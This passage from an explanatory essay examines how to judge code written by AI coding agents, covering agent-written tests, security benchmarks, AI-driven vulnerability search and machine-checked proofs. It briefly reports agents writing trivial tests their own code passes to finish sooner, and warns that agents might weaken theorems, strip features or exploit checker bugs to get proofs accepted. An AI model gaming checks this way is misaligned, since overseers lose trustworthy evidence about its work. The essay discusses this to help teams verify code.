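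The SWE-Cycle evidence is weaker than it looks because the two tasks are scored with different tests. When an agent only has to write the fix, the official tests check it. In the full task, the judge uses the agent's own tests and, if they are poor, improves them with the help of the official ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for how its code ran rose from 57% on the fix-only task to 90% on the full one, while its score for how the code read fell from 68% to 61%. Easier tests may account for part of the rise. SWE-Cycle also reports that agents doing the full task often wrote trivial tests that their own code would pass, apparently to finish sooner.

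Choosing between candidate patches is a better use of these tests, because they only have to favor the correct one. Claude Opus 5's tests in SWEPatchTest pass about 67% of correct patches and 14% of incorrect ones. Given one of each, picking the patch that passes, or choosing at random if both or neither do, would select the correct one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. This assumes that the two verdicts are independent and that the agent wrote the tests without seeing either patch. Tests written around the incorrect patch could easily favor it. Lu, Wang and colleagues mention two earlier systems that choose this way, CodeT for programming problems and Google's BRT Agent for bug fixes.

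Learning to write tests may also make a model better at fixing bugs. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained one small model on examples of bug fixing and another on the same examples plus examples of test writing. The second model solved 4 to 8 percentage points more issues on three versions of SWE-bench. It also had about three times as much training data, which may explain part of the improvement.

Agent-written tests can also detect when later edits change what the code does. Copying the expected answers from the program's output is reasonable for this purpose if the program is already right. If `page_count` has worked for years, a test that records its answers for 20, 21 and 25 items will fail when a later edit changes any of them. Konstantinou and colleagues note that most earlier test-generation techniques were designed to detect such changes and assume that the current behavior is correct.

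It is less clear how well agent-written tests catch faults over time. The stub in SWE Atlas stands in for a later breakage, and even the best agents' tests fell short in more than half of the tasks. But none of these studies followed agent-written tests through months of real changes to count the faults they caught. A team that wants such tests can at least run mutation testing on them and have a person confirm the expected answers once before relying on them. Without that confirmation, the five-line test would preserve the error, because it would fail if someone fixed the empty third page.

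## Working code with security holes

Functional tests check whether a program does what its users need. Attackers use the program in ways that nobody intended, so code can pass all its tests and still give a stranger access to the customer database. Someone who publishes a package under an invented name may put a security hole (a *vulnerability*) in it deliberately, but an agent can also leave one by accident. In most experiments where researchers attacked code written by language models, about half or more of the working programs had at least one vulnerability.

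### A file from outside the folder

Suppose the shop keeps its invoices in one folder, and an agent writes the function that fetches them for customers:

```python
from pathlib import Path

FOLDER = Path("/srv/shop/invoices")

def download(name: str) -> bytes:
    """Return the invoice with this file name."""
    return (FOLDER / name).read_bytes()

def test_download():
    (FOLDER / "1042.pdf").write_bytes(b"an invoice")
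    assert download("1042.pdf") == b"an invoice"
```

The test passes, and so would tests with a hundred other invoices. But visitors can also read files outside the invoice folder, a flaw programmers call *path traversal*. In a file path, `..` means the folder above, so a visitor who asks for `../secret.txt` gets a file from the shop's main folder, where a program might keep its passwords. The full path `/srv/shop/secret.txt` works too, because when joining two paths, Python ignores the first if the second starts with a slash.

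If `page_count` were wrong for one item count in a million, the shop would hardly notice. An equally rare fault in `download` matters a lot, because attackers search for the input that triggers it. Random testing and years of ordinary use are therefore weaker evidence that code is secure than that it works.

This test would catch the hole:

```python
import pytest

def test_stays_in_folder():
    secret = FOLDER.parent / "secret.txt"
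    secret.write_text("password")
    for name in ["../secret.txt", str(secret)]:
        with pytest.raises(Exception):   # any refusal will do
            download(name)
```

The test has to create the secret file first. Otherwise the faulty function would raise an error because the file didn't exist, and the test would pass.

An agent could satisfy the new test by deleting every `../` and any leading slash from the name. A visitor could then ask for `....//secret.txt`. Deleting the `../` in the middle leaves `../secret.txt`, and the hole is back. A functional test only has to show that some permitted requests work, but the security requirement is that every forbidden request fails, and nobody can list them all. A better fix checks where the path ends up, however the visitor wrote it:

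```python
    path = (FOLDER / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(FOLDER):
        raise ValueError("outside the invoice folder")
    return path.read_bytes()
```

Even in this version, the customer who owns invoice 1042 can request 1043 and read another customer's invoice. This is a gap in the requirements, because nobody specified who may read which invoice, and no test of file paths would reveal it.

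### Scoring function and security together

In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool, programming tasks that invite well-known security mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026). The 2021 study didn't test whether the programs worked.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) scored the same programs for both function and security. The researchers described 28 small web services, such as a forum and a calculator, and asked models to write each one in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. Each program first had to pass functional tests. The researchers then ran attacks that security experts had written for that service. Most attacks sent malicious requests, and others searched the program's database for badly protected passwords.

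OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 60%. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share that worked and resisted every attack tried, at 35%. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Each model's share of secure programs is an upper limit, because attacks that weren't tried might have succeeded.

The calculator shows how the easiest solution can be insecure. In many languages, that solution is to pass the visitor's text to `eval`, which runs it as code. This gives the right answer to every sum, but it also runs any program an attacker sends. Secure calculators were about 15% longer.

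Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on larger projects. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that once had a vulnerability, which someone later fixed and added tests for. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the risk. They then ran the project's functional tests on the new code, followed by the security tests.

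Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent program, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest share. Its code both worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8% of them. Someone who accepted all the code that passed the functional tests would have got secure code about 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, in the same program, had the highest score on both kinds of test together, at 12.9%.

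One of the insecure solutions was a function that checks passwords in Django. When an account has no usable password, the secure version still performs a dummy check so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately, so an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames exist. Both versions refuse the login, so a test that checks only the answer gives the same result for both.

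### Whether security has kept up

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, has run newer models on tasks from SusVibes. The first three rows below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with results from February to April 2026. The others come from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), published in September.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
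|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

Between the first row and the last, the share of tasks with working code roughly doubled, while the share with working and secure code rose sixfold. But the number of tasks per 100 that end in working, insecure code also rose, from 39 to 50, because agents now produce such code for many tasks they used to fail. A team that accepts any code that passes the functional tests would get more insecure solutions than before, even though they make up a smaller share of what it accepts (58% instead of 87%).

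The security company Veracode tested code from more than 100 models and found that 44% of it failed, a rate that had barely changed in four years of releases, according to *Specification Before Generation* (2026). An average over so many models can stay flat while the best ones improve. Kadam tested 13 current models and also found that the more capable ones wrote more secure code.

Endor Labs' scores aren't directly comparable with those in the SusVibes paper because it tells agents to follow security best practices and leaves out tasks whose security tests are too strict. Endor Labs gave Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent a secure score of 7.8%, compared with 11.8% in the paper.

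It also gives no credit for fixes that a model remembered or looked up. Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that excluding these fixes affects Claude Opus 5 most, lowering its secure score from 46.4% to 32.4%. Fable 5.1's score falls only from 41.3% to 37.4% (36.9% in the later post).

### Which holes agents leave

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LSCBench, a set of 450 coding tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. The instructions never mention security. Six models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. The benchmark deliberately favors vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, so agents should do better on ordinary work.

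| What the code must do | Attempts that worked and were secure |
|---|---|
| Stay within its own memory | 34% |
| Keep file access within bounds | 24% |
| Avoid running a visitor's text as commands or code | 24% |
| Check who may do what | 18% |
| Refuse to fetch addresses that an attacker supplies | 2% |
| Keep private data out of its replies | 1% |

The agents did best when the defense was a local check that careful programmers include anyway. They almost always failed when it depended on an unwritten policy, such as which data are private. `download` needs both a local check on the path and a policy that determines whether a customer may read invoice 1043.

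In one task, Kimi K3 had to write the part of a Java program that imports uploaded files in YAML, a text format for structured data. It wrote 207 lines, along with 33 checks of its own, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it used the YAML library's default parser, which creates any kind of object specified in the uploaded file. An attacker can use this to run code. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe parser and passed all the tests.

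Agents also copy security holes from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects in two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it wasn't. The share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when the similar code was insecure. The effect was much smaller for new web services in a folder of unrelated ones, where insecure services lowered the share by 3.4% compared with having no other services there. Warning the agents about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it, so an insecure function can still be copied if nobody fixes it before the agents start work.

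When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents spotted the hole in 69.9% of cases, so it is worth asking for a review. If a review removed 70% of Fable 5.1's insecure solutions in the earlier table and none of the secure ones, the secure share would rise from 42% to about 71%.

That figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so their result doesn't show how often an agent would object to code that is fine. An agent that finds a hole may also fail to close it. *SecProbe* (2026) scored agents on finding and repairing vulnerabilities in 353 tasks, and none fully succeeded in more than 30% of runs.

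### Asking for secure code

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code in the prompt. This usually helps, but it can also break working code. The last row of the table comes from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), which ran Claude Code on 48 tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Added instruction | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | First list the likely weaknesses | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% |
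| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | Avoid this particular weakness | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | Make the code secure | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| LSCBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Make the code secure | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| 48 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Make the code secure | 94.2% → 88.8% | 86.7% → 87.9% |

Two other models on LSCBench, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, gained about 16 and 17 points in the last column and lost no working code. Gains on SusVibes are smaller partly because its agents already had a general security reminder, so the table shows only the effect of further guidance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had little room to improve on its 48 tasks, and the code it broke nearly canceled out the holes it closed.

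The differences between models may depend on whether they work through a problem before answering. In BaxBench, a general security reminder clearly helped the three reasoning models, which do this, but not the others. Telling a model exactly which weaknesses to avoid produced the most secure code, though usually fewer working programs.

On balance, the security reminder is worth adding for current models, as long as the functional tests run afterwards. But more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's LSCBench solutions still failed with the reminder, and the two weakest categories stayed near the bottom. A specific requirement such as "Customers may read only their own invoices" tells the agent which data are private, which "Make it secure" doesn't, and it can be tested.

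### What a scanner adds

A static security scanner reads code without running it and looks for dangerous patterns. A typical rule follows text from a visitor's request through the program and warns if the text reaches a file operation unchecked. That rule would flag the first version of `download`. It might also flag the repaired version if the scanner didn't recognize `is_relative_to` as a check. The scanner wouldn't report the problem with invoice 1043, because general rules don't cover who owns an invoice.

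Vero and colleagues decided against scoring programs with scanners because scanners miss holes and raise false alarms. They cite studies in which detection rates varied widely between languages, frameworks and types of vulnerability, and in which scanners missed some types entirely. A single miss rate would therefore be of little use for judging a particular project. But unlike attacks, scanners can consider paths through a program that no test takes.

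A team can test a scanner on past vulnerabilities in the team's own code by running it on the versions from before and after each fix. The scanner has missed the vulnerability if it gives no warning about the old version, and has raised a false alarm if it gives the same warning about the fixed one.

Suppose a scanner misses half of the insecure solutions and flags a fifth of the secure ones. (These rates are made up.) Of every 100 working solutions by Fable 5.1 on Endor Labs' tasks, about 42 are secure and 58 are not. The scanner would pass 34 of the secure ones and 29 of the others, so the secure share would rise only from 42% of all working solutions to 54% of those that pass.

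When an agent revises its code until the scanner reports no warnings, the familiar problem arises that the same check both guides the revisions and judges the result. Kadam compared published techniques for improving models' code and found that the security techniques reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. A similar loop with a general code analyzer lowered scores on one set of functional tests by up to ten points. Scores on newer problems showed no clear drop, so the loss may be specific to the older tests, which the models had probably seen in training.

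### Searching finished code with AI

Language models can also search finished code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview do this for open-source projects, and outside security firms checked some of the results. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026) and include findings by other Claude models.

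| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 94% applies only to the reviewed findings. Those were probably not a random sample, as Help Net Security points out, so the rate could be much lower among the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed. Anthropic's count of confirmed findings also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers decide not to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review.

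The model often rated its findings as more serious than they were. Among 27 published vulnerabilities, it rated 13 too high and one too low. It gave a critical rating to a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long jobs, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. Such conditions are hard to see in source code.

In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check findings and write patches. Since May, the patched share of reported vulnerabilities has risen only from 6% to 12%. Anthropic has now published details of many findings, which answers part of the objection.

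A company could run the same kind of search on an agent's code before accepting it. A confirmed finding is a good reason to reject the code. An empty report is weaker evidence for accepting it, because nobody knows how many holes the models miss. A second model may catch some of those, since models don't all fail on the same tasks. On LSCBench, the best of six models wrote working, secure code for 25% of tasks, but for 44% of tasks at least one of the six did.

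### What people would have written

The published findings include flaws in OpenSSL, Linux, PostgreSQL and nginx, all software that people have tested, reviewed and used for decades. One flaw let somebody without a password crash PostgreSQL's login process. The server should record each refusal when it turns down a client's request for either of two kinds of encryption, but refusing one kind erased the record of refusing the other. A client that kept alternating between the two could make the function handling these requests call itself until it ran out of memory. An ordinary client has no reason to do this, so ordinary use was unlikely to expose the fault.

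Long-tested human code therefore has security holes too, and a good record in use doesn't rule them out. But we can't tell from the dashboard whether people write more holes than agents do, because its totals aren't rates per program or per line, and they depend on how many projects the models searched and how thoroughly.

SusVibes can't settle this either. It includes only tasks where a programmer's original code worked but was insecure, so those programmers would score 100% for function and 0% for security. The agents' 12.9% for security looks good by comparison only because the benchmark leaves out features that people wrote securely the first time.

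Earlier studies came closer to a fair comparison. In one by Perry and colleagues, which Kadam describes, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. That assistant was far weaker than today's agents, and its users still did much of the work. In a fair test now, experienced programmers and current agents would work from the same specifications, and both sets of programs would face the same attacks. None of these experiments did that, so a team can't conclude from the 42% in Endor Labs' results whether an agent's code is less secure than a colleague's.

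## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave unproved

An attacker needs only one input that a program's tests missed. A formal proof is an argument about the code itself, so it can cover every input, and a computer checks each step. Such proofs used to be rare because experts took years to write them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had written proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company. The proofs are far stronger evidence than passed tests, but only for the stated property and under the assumed conditions.

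### Proving `page_count` for every shop

A correct `page_count` can return `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page`. The property-based test set two requirements, that all the items fit and that the last page isn't empty, and tried them on generated pairs of numbers. A proof uses letters instead. Let *p* be the number of items per page and *q* the result. The division leaves a remainder *r* between 0 and *p* − 1, so

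*qp* + *r* = items + *p* − 1

Rearranging this gives both requirements:

- *qp* = items + (*p* − 1 − *r*). The part in brackets is never negative, because *r* is at most *p* − 1. So *qp* is at least the number of items, and everything fits.
- (*q* − 1)*p* = items − 1 − *r*. This is always less than the number of items, so the last page has something on it.

These two lines cover every shop with at least one item per page, however many products it has.

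The same argument fails for the faulty version, `items // per_page + 1`, because its last page has something on it only if the division leaves a remainder. When there is no remainder, as with 20 items at ten per page, the requirement is false and cannot be proved. A tester finds this case only by thinking to try 20 items or by luck, but anyone who attempts the proof runs into it.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

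Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library has one or more *entry points*, short functions that pass the fuzzer's bytes to the library. For a library that reads the shop's orders, one might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_order(data, size);   // the library function under test
    return 0;
}
```

The function contains no expected answer, so the only requirement is that the program ends normally whatever bytes it receives. Anthropic and Theorem turned this requirement into a theorem for each of 239 entry points, about two per library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the details. In words, each theorem is:

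*For every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally.*

A normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion (a line that stops the program if a condition that should always hold is false). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

A proof can cover them because it reasons about a loop once instead of following every pass through it. Suppose `parse_order` counts commas:

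```c
for (size_t i = 0; i < size; i++)
    if (data[i] == ',') commas++;
```

The proof that this loop never reads outside the input starts by showing that `i` never exceeds `size`. This is true at the start, when `i` is 0. Each pass keeps it true, because the loop runs only while `i` is less than `size` and adds 1 to `i` each time. It therefore holds after any number of passes, for an input of any size. Since the program reads a byte only when `i` is less than `size`, every read falls inside the input. If the programmer had typed `<=` instead of `<`, the last pass would read one byte too many and the proof would fail at this step. An ordinary test could easily pass, because there is usually something in memory at that address.

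Claude found many bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs. One of them, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. According to Anthropic, some had gone unnoticed for years.

Fuzzers can miss such faults because so few inputs trigger them. Suppose a program fails only when a four-byte field holds one particular value. Random bytes would hit that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a hundred million runs would have about a 98% chance of missing it. Real fuzzers do better because they favor inputs that reach new parts of the code, but a proof has to cover the value however rare it is.

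Claude patched bugs it found. A proof that depends on such a patch does not apply to the unpatched version, which some users may still run. Claude could not verify some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets and the proofs for targets that needed no changes.

### Why the proofs concern machine code

Programmers write most such libraries in languages like C, but the theorems are about the instructions that a compiler produced for RISC-V processors. A proof about the C source would have to assume that the compiler translates it correctly. Claude's C Compiler, for example, gave the constant `-8u` the wrong value when compiling correct source code, and a proof about the source would not have revealed the error.

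*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a further reason. Proving something about source code requires a precise description of its language, and each language needs its own. Programs in all of them end up as machine instructions, so one description of the processor covers them all.

A proof about machine code must also account for hardware limits. The proof of `page_count` assumed that whole numbers can be any size, which is true in Python. Many languages store them in 32 bits, and a sum that is too large wraps round to a small number. With 4,294,967,290 items at ten per page, adding 9 gives 3, and the function returns zero pages. A proof about the machine instructions covers this case, provided the description of the addition instruction includes the wrapping.

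Machine-checked proofs can be much longer than the code they verify. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both report that Claude's proofs total 180 million lines. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. For comparison, the people who proved the C compiler CompCert correct wrote proofs eight times as long as the compiler, according to the blog of Dafny, a programming language designed for verification (Dafny, 2025).

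RISC-V is simpler than the processors in most computers, which makes the proofs easier but less directly useful. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with glibc, a different version of the standard C library. Those programs are built from the same source code, so a mistake in it would probably have shown up in the RISC-V proof too. The proof is therefore good evidence that an x86 program is correct, but it doesn't prove it.

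Moving proofs from RISC-V to x86 takes a lot of work. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports that a small function that checks whether two pieces of text are equal takes 14 instructions in the simpler C library on RISC-V and 316 in the version glibc selects for the x86 processor in the comparison. Leip's team has proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc, but the theorem assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins.

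### How a small program can check 180 million lines

Claude wrote its proofs for Rocq, a *proof assistant* formerly called Coq. Rocq breaks each proof into elementary steps, and a small part of it, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. In the proof of `page_count`, one step goes from "*r* is at most *p* − 1" to "*p* − 1 − *r* is not negative". Finding the right steps can take a long search, but checking them only requires applying the rules.

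Nobody has to read a machine-checked proof or trust whoever wrote it, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025). If a language model invents a step, he writes, "the proof checker will reject any invalid proof" and the agent has to try again.

Retries don't weaken proof checking the way they weaken tests, because a correct kernel never accepts a wrong proof, even after a million tries. But this holds only if the agent can't change the theorem. If it can, the easiest way to get a proof accepted may be to prove a weaker theorem.

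People therefore still have to read the theorem, the definitions it uses, and the *axioms*, which are the statements the proof takes for granted. In 2026 Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, another proof assistant. Anthropic ran two checks that are short regardless of the proof's length. It listed the axioms, which were only Lean's three standard ones, and used a comparison tool to confirm that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's main mathematical library.

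### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

The theorems about the 123 libraries have narrower limits than the phrase "formally verified library" suggests:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| The code that 239 entry points can reach | Functions that no entry point calls, or that real programs call differently |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs with a single thread | Faults that arise when several threads change the same data |
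| A fixed amount of memory | Machines with a different amount |
| RISC-V and Linux as Anthropic described them | Other processors, and any behavior that the description gets wrong |
| Whether the program exits normally | Whether its answer is right |

The last row matters most to anyone deciding whether to accept an agent's code. A version of `parse_order` that ignored its input and simply returned would never crash, so a no-crash theorem about it would be true and easy to prove. An agent that is allowed to edit the code as well as prove things about it could remove a feature to make the proof work, so the library's ordinary tests have to guard against that.

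A proof that code never crashes would also miss most of the mistakes in earlier sections. The empty third page doesn't cause a crash, and neither does showing one customer another's invoice. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs like these and found that the simplest worked best. Such a search finds some bugs but can't prove that none remain.

Proving that code gives the right answers requires a description of what those answers are. For widely used file formats, a public standard may already provide one. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows its published standard, RFC 1950. This is a much stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, but most software has no such standard.

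### A sorting function that returns nothing

Writing the description yourself is harder than it looks. Suppose the shop needs a function that puts prices in ascending order, and somebody writes the requirement "each price in the output is no higher than the next". An agent could submit this:

```python
def sort_prices(prices):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two prices in the wrong order, so it meets the requirement, and the kernel would accept a proof that it does. The obvious repairs still allow other wrong answers. In this table, the input is the list 3, 1, 3, and each row adds a requirement to those above it.

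| Requirement added | A wrong output that still satisfies them all |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains the same values as the input and no others | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each value occurs as often as in the input | None |

The full specification needs only the first and last of these requirements. For every input, the output must be in order and contain every value exactly as often as the input does. Only the output 1, 3, 3 satisfies both.

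Even this specification may not be enough for a real shop. If the function sorts whole products by price, two products at the same price could come out in either order, and the list might change every time a customer reloads the page. The specification also doesn't limit how long the function can take, so a function too slow to use could still satisfy it.

Based on the table, one way to test a specification is to write some deliberately wrong programs and check whether the specification rules them out. This is mutation testing applied to the specification instead of the tests. Programs that return an empty result, a constant or the unchanged input are good ones to start with, since they take a minute to write and expose the worst omissions.

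A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a language model that had to translate an incorrect calculation into Lean. The original calculation concluded that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51, when the right answer is 45. The model's translation made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, and Lean accepts a proof of it.

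Models often write formal statements that don't match the intended meaning. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of the Lean statements that an agent wrote for graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. If both figures refer to the same set of statements, about a third of those that compiled had the wrong meaning. Another model can catch some of these mistakes, but in a study of program specifications, model judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

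### What a proof has to trust

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people think it means. It includes the specification, the description of the machine, the proof checker and any unverified code that the verified code relies on.

The trusted base of a machine-checked proof, meaning everything assumed correct without proof, can be large. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the machine code behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. A team can review 26,000 lines, but programs of that size usually contain bugs. Researchers have traced bugs in verified systems to each part of the trusted base.

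CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith, their generator of random C programs, and found that the compiler silently miscompiled some of them. These bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover, such as the code that first interprets the C source. They found no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, a stage where other compilers had many.

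CompCert's description of a processor contained a mistake. One instruction has 16 bits for a number, but the description set no limit on its size, so the compiler could produce a number that didn't fit. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the real one was different. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so nobody got a wrong program.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were where verified code met unverified components such as the operating system or the network. The researchers then built a testing tool focused on these boundaries, and it could detect 13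 of the 16 bugs.

More recently, ten agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had Claude attack the library. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105 million runs.

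The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they exposed two faults outside the scope of the proofs. One was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file records the size of the data it contains, and lean-zip relied on that figure without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

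The other fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime sets aside *n* + 24 bytes. If *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program can write far more than 23 bytes into the space. The same wrapping broke `page_count`, but this fault puts at risk every Lean program that reads a file in this way, including programs with flawless proofs.

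The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is due at least partly to Lean itself, which, like safe Rust, prevents most memory errors in any program, whether or not anyone proves theorems about it. The theorem that decompression recovers the original data is also weaker than it sounds, because a library that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. The developers also proved facts about the compression format that would not hold for such a library.

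Even the proof checker, the part people trust most, can be wrong. In July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted it, as did Nanoda, a separately written checker. Three days later, a user traced the false proof to a bug in the kernel. The proof used no suspicious axioms, so the usual inspection would not have exposed it. A second checker is still worth running, but its approval isn't fully independent evidence, because people working separately can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

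Another false proof was easier to spot. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. Given an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has an optional command that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits could therefore combine the two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel worked as intended, and the list of axioms contained an extra entry for the compiled code, so anyone who read the list would have known to be suspicious.

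Bugs like these two are rarer than faults in test suites, and neither is evidence that an agent has used one to pass off wrong code. But an agent that searches for any way to get a proof accepted might find one by accident, as agents have done with bugs in test environments. A team can reduce the risk by checking the finished proof with a separate, up-to-date copy of the checker, in an environment the agent can't alter.

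### Whether proof will become routine

Anthropic and Theorem present their project as the start of something much larger. Kleppmann had predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Writing proofs certainly takes less work than it used to, but the standard comparison, with seL4, exaggerates the change. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, while verifying the 123 libraries took a few weeks. However, the proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof covers about 8,700 lines of C and shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash.

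The Signal project is better evidence that agents can prove more ambitious properties, such as *forward secrecy*: an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. But people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted proofs only of the approved versions.

Tolmach and Klaus agree that AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but argue that the hard part is now deciding what to prove and describing the program accurately. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells that kind of expertise, just as Anthropic and Theorem have an interest in proofs looking easy, but their evidence is still good. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially a textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI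 systems, such formal models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

These results don't contradict the 123-library project, because that project didn't need a model to guess what a program was for or how it worked. Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from existing fuzz tests and proved properties of the actual machine code. Proof could therefore become routine fairly soon for requirements shared by nearly all software, such as not crashing. The evidence is much weaker for requirements particular to one customer, because somebody has to write those down correctly first.

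Category Labs is verifying the software behind a blockchain. Its proof about the design of one feature exposed mistakes in the design but could miss places where the code departed from it. Its proof about the code of another feature exposed undefined behavior that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

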